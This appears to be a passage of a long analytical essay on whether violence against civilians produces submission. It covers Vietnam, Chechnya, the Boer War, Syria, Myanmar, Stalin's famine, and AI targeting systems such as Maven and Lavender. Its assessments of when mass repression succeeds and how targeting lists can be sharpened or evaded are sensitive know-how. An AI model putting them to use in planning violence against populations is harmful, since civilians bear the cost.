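If bombs are as likely to kill bystanders as rebels, a villager who feels no anger may still seek protection by joining whoever has tunnels, guns and warnings of air raids. If this explanation is right, bombing will drive people to the rebels even if they blame the rebels for bringing the bombs, and an attacker could do better by offering real safety to people who stay out of the fight. An apology or compensation might reduce the desire for revenge, but it would not make a bombed village safer.

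The loss of government services seems to help the insurgency later. Dell and Querubin found that security in the bombed hamlets had worsened by the next quarter, but local administration and schooling showed no clear effect yet. The loss of teachers and officials therefore cannot explain the first rise in rebel activity, though it could help sustain it. Truong Nhu Tang, a senior Viet Cong leader, wrote that school closures in 1971 helped recruitment. Economic damage appeared smaller and slower than the damage to security, but the estimates are noisy.

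A rebel group also has to protect its reputation. If people help it partly because they expect it to last, it has to strike back after an air raid to show that it survived. This could explain why attacks in Afghanistan rose whether or not the raids had killed civilians. It explains Vietnam much less well, because a wish to look strong would not by itself get local people to fill a village guerrilla squad or stop the government from collecting taxes.

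### Emptying the countryside

Bombing might still weaken an insurgency if it drove villagers away from the rebels. Some Americans hoped for this in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces until 1968, remarked that the air war "does deprive the enemy of population, doesn't it?" The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that mass migration to the cities would leave a rural revolution without enough people to win. This is closer to brute force than to coercion, because the villagers only have to leave, whatever they think of the rebels.

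Dell and Querubin found no clear evidence that bombing emptied the hamlets they studied, and conclude that it caused limited migration at most. But their estimate is compatible with anything from a population fall of about 12 percent a quarter to a rise of 9 percent, which is too wide a range to settle the question. Many people fled the war in South Vietnam. However, one peasant who had moved to Saigon said that some of his poorer neighbours had gone to government areas and then returned to their ruined village because they could not make a living elsewhere.

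## When has mass violence produced submission?

Bombing seems to have made South Vietnam's government lose control of many villages, but some governments have treated civilians with extreme brutality and won. Russia crushed the Chechen rebels, Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers, and Syria's rulers suppressed dissent in the city of Hama for almost thirty years. There is also some statistical evidence that brutality can work, and the best-known study is about Chechnya.

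### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Chechnya is a small, mostly Muslim republic in the mountains of southern Russia. Its rebels drove out the Russian army in 1996, and the army came back in October 1999. By the spring of 2000 the rebels had stopped defending towns and turned to ambushes and mines.

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) examined 159 artillery strikes on Chechen towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005, fired from bases at Shali and Khankala. The gunners at Shali followed a Russian doctrine of firing at random times, without waiting for signs of the enemy, so that rebels could never move around safely. At Khankala, most of the shelling came from accidents and drunkenness. One Russian commander said his soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay". Shells hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. If the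 gunners did not choose settlements for their rebel activity, comparing those that were hit with those that were not comes close to an experiment.

Lyall paired each artillery strike with a similar place that had not been shelled. He matched them on factors including population, poverty, altitude, the local rebel commander, the presence of a Russian garrison, and rebel attacks and Russian raids in the previous 90 days. He then compared how the number of rebel attacks changed in the shelled and unshelled places.

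| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Shelling reduced attacks by about 0.51 per strike, or 24 percent. Across all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136. Strikes that killed people were associated with fewer attacks afterwards, so there was no sign that deaths set off revenge in the village itself.

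Lyall thinks villagers may have blamed the rebels for drawing the shelling and pressed them to stop attacking. But the Shali guns were also meant to make roads and forest paths dangerous, which could have reduced attacks by restricting the rebels' movement, regardless of what villagers thought. The study cannot separate these two explanations, and only Lyall's involves submission.

A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that the Russian fire pattern was random. Lyall's checks are fairly reassuring. The strikes were spread evenly over the days of the week, and no village characteristic predicted shelling much better than chance. He accepts that commanders may have known things about particular villages that his data do not show, which is why he also matched villages on earlier violence.

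A bigger limitation is that the study measures the effect of slightly more violence in a place that had already seen a great deal. The 159 strikes killed at least 265 people, fewer than two per strike, in a war that killed an estimated 15,000 to 25,000 civilians. Soldiers were also raiding villages that were not shelled, so the study compares brutal treatment with and without shelling. Lyall notes that Russia never tried to win people over, so nobody can say whether that would have worked better.

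### Did the revenge happen somewhere else?

Emil Souleimanov and David Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?* (2016), answered Lyall with ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages. They distinguished random shelling from retribution, in which soldiers punish a village for something rebels did nearby. Chechen custom obliges a man to avenge a murdered relative, but an attack close to home would bring the soldiers back to his family. Souleimanov and Siroky found that avengers therefore waited and then attacked in other areas.

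Lyall looked for attacks displaced to villages within five kilometres and found none. Attacks fell by about 7 percent near the shelled villages and 6 percent near those that were not shelled. He also found that rebels who attacked a shelled village were most likely to do so in the first two weeks. But neither test would detect a man who left to join a group in another district and waited a year before attacking.

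As Lyall points out, interviews with victims who became rebels are biased because they leave out those who considered rebelling but stayed at home. So Souleimanov and Siroky show that delayed revenge happened, but not that there was enough of it to outweigh the drop in attacks that Lyall measured. The safest conclusion is that shelling reduced attacks in the shelled villages for about three months, but its effect on the whole war is unknown.

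### Zhukov's threshold

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, tries to explain why government violence ends some rebellions and feeds others. He assumes that civilians care most about staying alive and support whichever side's followers are in less danger. Each side then tries to hurt the other's supporters more than its own supporters get hurt. In simplified form, the government comes out ahead when

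s₁·G > s₂·R

G is the amount of violence the government uses, and R is the amount the rebels use. The variable s₁ is the share of government violence that hits rebel supporters, and s₂ is the share of rebel violence that hits government supporters.

Suppose three-quarters of rebel attacks hit the intended people but only a quarter of the government's do. If the rebels can manage at most 100 attacks a month, the government needs more than 300 to hit more of its intended targets than they can, and about 225 of those attacks will hit somebody else. If its information improves so that half of its attacks hit the right people, it needs just over 150, and about 75 will hit somebody else. Below this threshold the rebels can match the government and its violence helps them recruit, but above it they lose people faster than they can replace them.

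The model assumes that people who side with the government are safe from its violence, but random shelling endangers them too. The model works only if the government offers its supporters some protection, such as a guarded village or a place in a militia. Even overwhelming violence therefore needs the kind of assurance that Schelling described to produce submission.

Zhukov compared about 35,000 incidents of government violence, including arrests as well as air strikes, with 9,500 incidents of rebel violence in Chechnya's districts between 2000 and 2012. In one version of his estimates, rebel attacks rose and then fell as government operations increased. An average district had less than one rebel attack in the month after no operations, 18 after 100 operations, and less than one again after 250. Another version put the threshold for the decline at 187 operations a month.

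Few districts experienced that many operations. The average was 17 a month, so the estimates rest on rare cases at the levels of violence that matter most to the theory. The version with a threshold of 187 also predicts 297 rebel attacks just before the drop, though no district in the data had more than 64 in a month. Causation may also run the other way, since an army can carry out 250 operations a month in one district only if the rebels are too weak to stop it. Zhukov weighted the data to make districts more comparable, but he could not include everything the commanders knew.

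Zhukov found a similar rise and fall in rebellion in 60 to 96 percent of the 71 countries he examined, depending on the data and method. In a few countries, more government violence was followed only by more rebellion. He suggests that those governments never reached their threshold. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that the government did not kill enough people.

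### The Boer War

Britain's defeat of the Boers is one of the clearest cases where mass suffering helped produce a surrender. The Boers, white settlers of mostly Dutch descent, ruled two republics in southern Africa. British troops had captured both capitals by June 1900, but Boer horsemen carried on a guerrilla war. Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), argues that governments attack civilians when they are desperate to avoid defeat or reduce their own losses, or when they want to annex land and see its inhabitants as a threat. The war against the Boers was lasting much longer and costing much more than Britain had expected.

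British soldiers burned about 30,000 farmhouses, slaughtered the livestock and moved Boer families into camps. They also divided the countryside with barbed wire and some 8,000 small forts. About 28,000 Boers, around a tenth of the Boer population, died in the camps, mostly of disease. Most of the dead were children. Perhaps 20,000 black Africans died in separate camps.

In May 1902 Boer delegates voted 54 to 6 to accept British rule. They cited their families' suffering, but also the lack of food on the burned land and the lack of any hope of foreign help. Since late 1901 the British had been leaving newly homeless families on the open grassland, so the guerrillas had to look after them. By the end, more than 5,000 Boers were fighting on the British side. The British campaign therefore combined punishment with denial.

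The peace terms were generous to the Boers. Britain paid to rebuild farms and promised self-government. By 1907 a former Boer general was running the Transvaal, one of the two former Boer republics, and in 1910 he became the first prime minister of a united South Africa. After forcing the Boers to surrender, Britain kept them loyal largely by letting them govern themselves and the black majority.

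In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), Downes concluded that mass violence against civilians can defeat guerrillas who live among a small population in a small area and have no foreign sanctuary or supplies. The Boer republics were large, but they had so few rural families that the British army could put most of them in camps.

Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran (2010) later studied wars between states. They distinguished attacks on civilians intended to make the enemy surrender from attacks intended to clear people off a piece of land. Counting victories can be misleading. States often turn to starvation or terror in long wars of attrition, which are hard to win anyway, so these methods may look less effective than they are. Clearing people off land is brute force rather than coercion, and it may look more effective than it is because an army usually has to be winning to attempt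 it.

### Hama, Chechnya and Sri Lanka

In February 1982 the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that had been fighting the Syrian government for several years, led an uprising in Hama, a city of perhaps 250,000 people. President Hafez al-Assad's forces surrounded the city, shelled its old quarters and then searched them house by house. They killed somewhere between 10,000 and 40,000 people in about four weeks.

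After the attack on Hama, the Brotherhood's armed campaign ended, and no serious revolt followed until 2011. But the attack came at the end of a longer crackdown. In 1980 the government had made membership of the Brotherhood punishable by death, and it had been arresting and killing suspected members ever since. Damascus merchants had also refused to support a general strike. The rest of the country saw what happened to Hama when it rebelled, and understood that cities would be left alone if they stayed quiet.

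Russia's victory in Chechnya took longer. The Real News Network's *The Case for Chechnya* describes the republic as slightly smaller than Wales, with around a million people. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers there, or about one for every 13 inhabitants. They blockaded villages and checked everyone's papers, and many of the people they took away never returned. By Lyall's figures, the number of active rebels fell from at least 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 in 2005.

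From 2000 Moscow also worked through Akhmad Kadyrov, a Muslim leader who had supported the rebels in the previous war. He offered amnesties to former comrades and recruited many of them into his own militia. Rebels who stayed in the forest put their families in danger. In 2004 the rebels' defence minister, Magomed Khambiev, gave himself up after security forces seized dozens of his relatives. This was cruel but not random, because Khambiev knew how to get them released. After rebels killed Kadyrov that year, his son Ramzan took over the militia and became Chechnya's president in 2007. Russia got an obedient Chechnya, but it had to give the Kadyrovs large subsidies and considerable freedom to run the republic.

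Sri Lanka's war ended when the government destroyed the Tamil Tigers, who had fought since the 1980s for a separate state in the north and east of the island. In 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters and later worked with the government. The navy then sank most of the ships that brought the Tigers their weapons. In early 2009 the army trapped the remaining Tigers and about 330,000 civilians in a shrinking strip of coast. The army shelled areas where it had told civilians to shelter, while the Tigers shot people who tried to leave. A United Nations panel found that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died.

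The Sri Lankan army defeated the Tamil Tigers in May 2009, killing their leader, and the group never fought again. But most Tamils still wanted to govern themselves. Tamils continued to oppose the government by peaceful means, and in 2013 the main Tamil party won 30 of the 38 seats on the Northern Province's new council.

### What these victories had in common

| Case | Population | Outside supply | Local allies | Result |
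|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boer republics | Few rural families, mostly in camps | Almost none by the end | Boers who joined the British | Surrender, then self-government |
| Hama | One surrounded city | Cut off during the siege | The ruling party and its supporters elsewhere | Silence until 2011 |
| Chechnya | About a million | Some money and fighters across the mountains | The Kadyrovs and former rebels | Obedience under a local strongman |
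| Sri Lanka | 330,000 civilians trapped at the end | Navy sank the supply ships | Karuna's faction | Destruction of the Tigers |

All four governments had plenty of troops on the ground and were willing to kill or move people on a large scale. But a list drawn from victories can be misleading, because governments that lost may have had the same advantages. Russia had most of them in its first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, but lost. It fought in the same small republic, flattened much of the capital and probably killed tens of thousands of civilians. Its army was in a terrible state, and it had found no Chechen ally with much of a following. Gaza had a small, trapped population, very little outside supply and a large Israeli force, but Hamas still ruled most Gazans at the end of 2025. Israel had no Palestinian partner willing and strong enough to replace Hamas.

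Of the conditions that help mass violence produce submission, local allies seem the hardest to do without. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall compared raids by pro-Russian Chechens with similar raids by Russian soldiers alone. Rebels carried out about 40 percent fewer attacks after the Chechen raids than after the Russian ones. Chechen militiamen spoke the language and knew which families had sons among the rebels, so they could tell whom to threaten.

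Jacqueline Hazelton makes a broader version of this argument in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021). She studied six governments that survived insurgencies, including those in Malaya, Oman and El Salvador. She argues that they won by making deals with rival elites, who brought them fighters and information, and by using force to cut the rebels off from civilians. She rejects the popular view that they won by governing better. In Malaya in the 1950s, British officials moved about half a million people into guarded villages and rationed their food. In Oman, the sultan enlisted surrendered rebels to fight their former comrades.

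Hazelton's cases count against the idea that winning people's affection is essential. But since none of her governments lost, she cannot show that losing governments made fewer deals or used less force. Malaya is also an odd example of brutality, because the conflict killed roughly 3,000 civilians in twelve years, a small fraction of the toll in Hama. Britain needed to control where people there lived and what they ate, and it could do that without killing many of them.

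There is only weak evidence that foreign support makes rebels harder to defeat. In Zhukov's 71 countries, rebels with outside help took slightly more violence to defeat on one measure and no more on another. The difference was much larger for secret police: governments with many secret police agencies reached the threshold with about half as much violence as others needed, or less. This fits the view that knowing whom to punish matters more than the amount of punishment. But governments do not acquire secret police at random, so other differences between them may explain the result.

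Foreign support for the government may matter too. Zhukov (2026), in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, argues that one side can keep attacking civilians while its rival holds back if the attacks are selective enough to make people comply. It may also do so if it believes a foreign backer or income from natural resources will let it survive without their cooperation. Reliance on foreign support helps explain why Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar stayed in power in Syria for so long and then fell so quickly.

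### Syria, 2011–2024

In 2011 Bashar al-Assad's troops fired on peaceful protesters, and the protests grew into a civil war. From 2012 his aircraft bombed rebel towns, often with barrel bombs, which are oil drums or similar containers packed with explosives and scrap metal. Despite the bombing, he had lost most of Syria by the summer of 2015.

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, began to recover lost territory after Russia sent its air force in September 2015 and Iran sent more militiamen. His forces surrounded rebel districts, cut off food and bombed them until they surrendered. Eastern Aleppo fell this way in December 2016 and Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, in the spring of 2018. By 2020 he controlled about two-thirds of the country. The United Nations estimates that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. About half the population fled their homes.

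The bombing in Syria drove people out more reliably than it made them obey. When a besieged district surrendered, the government put fighters and others who refused its terms on buses to Idlib, a rebel province on the Turkish border. This removed them from the cities but gathered Assad's most determined enemies in a place that Turkish troops helped protect.

Some Syrians who left the country seem to have stopped supporting any side in the war. Kristin Fabbe, Chad Hazlett and Tolga Sınmazdemir surveyed 1,384 Syrian refugees in Turkey and compared those whose homes barrel bombs had destroyed with similar refugees whose homes had survived. Barrel bombs are so inaccurate that they hit houses largely at random. Refugees who had lost a home felt more threatened by Assad, but they were less likely to support the opposition and more likely to say that no armed group represented them. Their lower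 support for the opposition was useful to Assad, even though they had not become loyal to him.

Rebels from Idlib attacked Aleppo on 27 November 2024 and took it within days. They entered Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled to Russia. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. His conscripts earned very little and had few reasons to die for him. On 4 December he ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but it was too late. The rebels had promised safety to soldiers who gave up, and most of the army stopped fighting. Iran's security forces, by contrast, stayed loyal enough to shoot crowds of protesters in January 2026.

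Assad's violence probably kept him in power for several more years, which might count as a success if that was all he wanted. But he needed foreign forces to retake most of the territory he ruled, and he never rebuilt an army or an economy that could hold it without them.

### Myanmar since the coup

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and soon began shooting demonstrators. The large street protests stopped, but thousands of young people went to the borderlands, where ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades trained them. The army burned more than 100,000 houses and bombed villages, schools and clinics. An air strike on the village of Pazigyi in April 2023 killed more than 160 people.

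The army lost ground despite all this. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive near the Chinese border, and in August 2024 they captured the army's regional headquarters at Lashio. A BBC study late that year found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country's territory, while its opponents held 42 percent.

Myanmar's army, which had begun conscription in 2024, recovered some towns in 2025 with the help of air strikes and large numbers of drones. But pressure from China, which closed border crossings and cut off supplies to the northern rebels, seems to have mattered at least as much. One ethnic army handed back Lashio in April 2025 under a deal China had arranged, and another agreed in October to give up two more towns. The rebels conceded when they lost their outside supplies, which fits the conditions in the earlier cases better than the idea that bombing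 broke the villagers' will.

The army then held elections between December 2025 and January 2026. It kept the main opposition party out and held no vote in about a fifth of townships. Its party won easily. The United Nations human rights office counted about 400 air attacks during the voting period, which killed at least 170 civilians. By then the army had prevented its opponents from governing in peace and had regained some territory, but it still could not make much of the country obey.

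Myanmar's military had been more successful, on its own terms, when it wanted people to leave rather than submit. In 2017 its soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the country's west, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Most were still there years later.

### What the records leave out

The numbers in many of these cases are unreliable because the winning government controlled the evidence. Assad's government never allowed an independent investigation in Hama, and survivors risked prison if they talked about it, so estimates of the dead differ by a factor of four. Sri Lanka kept independent journalists away from the last months of its war. In such places, people who stay quiet out of caution may look as though they have accepted their rulers.

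Similarly, rebel attacks are less likely to be recorded where violence has killed or driven out the people who would have noticed and reported them. To reduce this risk, Lyall drew on more than 35 sources, including newspapers, human rights groups and rebel websites. If shelling still made reporting harder, he would have overestimated the fall in attacks.

Other records make brutality look less effective than it was. After German soldiers destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo in 1941, the number of partisan groups in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. According to the historian Alexander Hill, whose work Lyall cites, the groups had split in half because German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large numbers, so the higher count didn't reflect a backlash. Hill concludes that the repression held down partisan attacks there until the autumn of 1943, when people could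 see that Germany was losing.

### Stalin's famine and eight decades of politics

The best evidence on how long such obedience lasts comes from Ukraine. After a poor harvest in 1932, Soviet officials confiscated food and stopped peasants from leaving to look for it elsewhere. More than three million people starved to death. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended to kill them, but survivors largely blamed Moscow.

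*Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) compares political behaviour after the famine across 386 districts. Because districts with many deaths may already have differed from others, the paper relies on the part of the death toll that unusual weather in 1931 and 1932 could explain. The table shows the estimated effect of doubling famine deaths, in standard deviations, a measure of how much districts typically differed from each other.

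| Behaviour | Moscow's power to punish it | Effect of doubling famine deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to Soviet partisans, 1941–44 | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| Votes against Soviet candidates, 1946–58 | Strong | −0.45 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–91 | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–14 | Weak | +0.36 |
| Protests against a pro-Russian president, 2009–13 | Weak | +0.50 |

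Places that had suffered more were more obedient while Moscow could punish them and more hostile when it could not. Under Stalin, voting against the only candidate was dangerous because the ballot was rarely secret. People in the worst-hit districts knew better than most what the government might do to them, and they were less likely to take the risk. These districts later had more protests against Soviet rule.

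These are different kinds of behaviour, so Rozenas and Zhukov also looked for changes within each period. The famine's effect on protests was largest in the winter of 1989–90, when police made arrests at far fewer demonstrations. Opposition to the partisans faded as the Red Army advanced and had reversed by 1944. That reversal is weaker evidence, because they measured opposition by the absence of partisan camps, and most of the area was under Soviet control again by early 1944.

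The method would also fail if the bad weather had affected later politics other than through the famine. Rozenas and Zhukov checked this in western Ukraine, which had similar weather but belonged to other countries at the time and escaped the famine. They did not find the same pattern there, which is good evidence for their explanation.

The fear could return quickly. In 2017 Rozenas and Zhukov used a survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists had seized territory in 2014. People who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to the separatists than their neighbours were. That difference disappeared in places the separatists had held for about three months, even though Ukraine had since regained control.

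Chechnya's history is similar. In 1944 Stalin deported almost the entire Chechen population to Central Asia, and a large share of them died. The survivors began returning in 1957 and did not start another war while the Soviet state was strong. When it began to collapse in 1991, Chechen nationalists overthrew the local Soviet government and declared independence within weeks. Zhukov concludes that a government that defeats its challengers through repression has to keep its police state in place, because relaxing it gives the next challenger an opportunity.

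## Do AI targeting and surveillance make force more effective?

A police state has to identify its opponents, which has usually taken large numbers of officers and informers. An air force that wants to hit rebels without killing their neighbours has a similar problem. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make these people easier to identify and help an attacker strike more targets in less time. Either improvement might make a government or a population more likely to comply. But an army can strike much faster without becoming more accurate, and greater accuracy may not win any concessions, so each effect needs separate evidence.

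### From raw data to a target list

The US military's main AI targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that helped analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

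Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what Maven did in that war. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It then listed possible targets, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranked them by strategic importance. For each target, it identified the American unit best placed to attack and suggested weapons and a direction of approach. Officers reviewed the target and could order the strike from the same screen. After the attack, Maven processed the damage reports and produced a new list within minutes.

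Maven included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Before the war, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates, according to a Washington Post report relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Hours before the bombing began, President Trump gave government agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The military kept using Claude in the meantime.

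### How much faster were the strikes?

Most of the published target counts come from the American government.

| Period in 2026 | Targets hit by American forces | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, from 28 February | More than 1,000 | US Central Command |
| To 11 March | More than 5,500 | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command |
| After the third week | 300 to 500 a day | CSIS |
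| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | The White House |

Cooper said in a video that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans made every final decision, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation similarly said that much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes in Maven, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports.

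The counts do not show how much AI contributed to the pace. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats a thousand targets in a day as more than humans could manage alone. But Cooper called the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Jewish World Review's *War games*), which would mean that planners with much older tools had managed about half as much. An air force also needs enough aircraft, missiles and crews to strike more targets, and the United States had spent years collecting intelligence on Iran.

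Speed is most useful against targets that move. A missile launcher may leave its hiding place for only a few minutes, and a commander may use a phone briefly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent and its drone attacks by 83 percent within ten days. A strategy of denial needs results like this, though Iran may have been saving weapons, and nobody has measured how much AI contributed.

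A faster attacker eventually runs out of fixed targets worth hitting. Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target", but by the White House's count American forces hit more than 7,000 further targets over the next four weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios's sources as saying that by July Cooper was telling Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran had still not accepted American terms. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

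### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, and the Guards still had a base next door. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from three months before the attack that shows people in front of the school.

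The American targeting database still listed the site as a Guards facility. The Los Angeles Times, citing unnamed officials, reported several missed chances to correct this. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that did not feed the main database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

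In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike. It judged that the United States had recklessly failed to verify the target, and called the attack a war crime (Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). The mission also said the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the officials' account. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November.

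How much AI contributed is still unclear. The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. In March, officials had told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not show that AI chose the school.

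The false entry was years old, so planners working without AI could have made the same mistake. They might have caught it if they had spent longer on each target, but a smaller, hurried team can miss things with any tool. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has found some, according to a person familiar with the work. The same technology may reduce such errors if commanders ask for these checks and allow time to act on the warnings.

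### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army had earlier used an AI system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine produced 100 in a day.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described another system, Lavender, in *+972 Magazine*, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The signs it used included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

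The officers said that a sample check had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time, and that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* repeats the 90 percent and 20-second figures and mentions an earlier investigation by The National, which found that Israel had repeatedly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas.

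The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its output was not a list of people approved for attack and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software linked people to armed groups and that humans approved the strikes, but they disagree about what the humans did before approving them.

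The 10 percent error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were correct, about 33,300 belonged to real members. That is more than the 25,000 to 30,000 fighters Hamas probably had at the start of the war, so the list must have included members of other groups or people who did not fight. One of Abraham's sources said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers.

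### Finding 20,000 fighters among 2 million people

A targeting system with a low error rate can still flag more civilians than fighters, because civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose 2 million people live in a territory and 20,000 of them are fighters. If a system flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, its list will contain 18,000 fighters and 19,800 civilians.

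In symbols, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

P(fighter | flagged) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

Here b is the share of the population who are fighters, s is the share of fighters the system flags, and f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of civilians it flags.

| Fighters caught | False-alarm rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
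| 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 19,800 | 48% |
| 99% | 1% | 19,800 | 19,800 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 1,980 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18,000 | 198 | 99% |
| 45% | 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate improves the list's accuracy far more than catching almost every fighter does. For a list to be 90 percent correct, as Abraham's sources claimed for Lavender, the system in this example could wrongly flag only about one civilian in a thousand. That rate is hard to verify, because a test on 10,000 known civilians would produce only about ten false alarms, and in a war nobody has a reliable record of who the civilians are.

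An attacker can also improve the list by narrowing the search. If other intelligence shows that all 20,000 fighters are among a particular 100,000 people, the original system flags 18,000 fighters and only 800 civilians. But in Kalyvas's account of civil war, such intelligence came mainly from neighbours whom the government could protect.

The list with more civilians than fighters might still deter people from fighting. A fighter has a 90 percent chance of being on it and a civilian only 1 percent, so if the attacker killed everyone on the list and nobody else, a person would be far safer as a civilian. Bombing a whole village creates no such difference in risk. Bystander deaths reduce the difference, though not by much at first. One per strike would raise a civilian's risk to about 3 percent.

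The difference matters only if a fighter who quits becomes safer. A system that relies on old phone records and past contacts may keep him on the list for years. If former fighters face the same 90 percent risk as active ones, nobody already on the list has a reason to stop. The attacker therefore needs a way to remove names and has to convince people that it will. Schelling thought every threat needed this assurance, and better detection does not provide it.

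### Hiding from the software

People who know what a system flags can change their behaviour. A fighter can leave his phone at home, borrow someone else's or send messages by courier. In the last row of the table, this halves the share of fighters caught while the number of civilians flagged stays the same. Civilians may also start to look more like fighters. Most Gazans had to move during the war, so a new address or phone number became much weaker evidence of membership in Hamas. But hiding also makes it harder for fighters to operate, as militants in Pakistan found, so surveillance can weaken an armed group even while the list of names it produces becomes less accurate.

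Armies hide their equipment as well. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open, which may describe many of Iran's fixed bases. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed a lot since then, but the figures suggest that Maven's advantage in 2024 was speed rather than accuracy.

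The attacker may also not notice that a system is failing. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was accurate about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 percent. Its developers had trained it on the wrong data. Planners in Vietnam had a similar problem because they saw only each hamlet's final grade.

### Internet access and killings in Syria

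The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied whether Syria's government killed more selectively where it could watch people online. She used software to identify which of tens of thousands of reported killings by government forces were aimed at particular people, then compared the results with internet access in each province.

In early results, Gohdes (2014) found that about one in four killings was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, and a smaller share where access was restricted. She attributes the difference to the government's ability to read messages and trace contacts when the network is open. Cutting off access makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but also leaves the government with less information about whom to attack.

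The comparison does not isolate the effect of surveillance. The University of Copenhagen's *CPH Tech Policy Brief 8*, a summary of her later book, reports that the government carried out large shutdowns together with violent offensives, so it may have decided to shell an area first and cut off the internet as part of the attack. The government also tended to have better access to informers in places it controlled, where the network was more likely to work. Witnesses in a blackout might also be less able to report how someone died, making a targeted killing harder to recognise.

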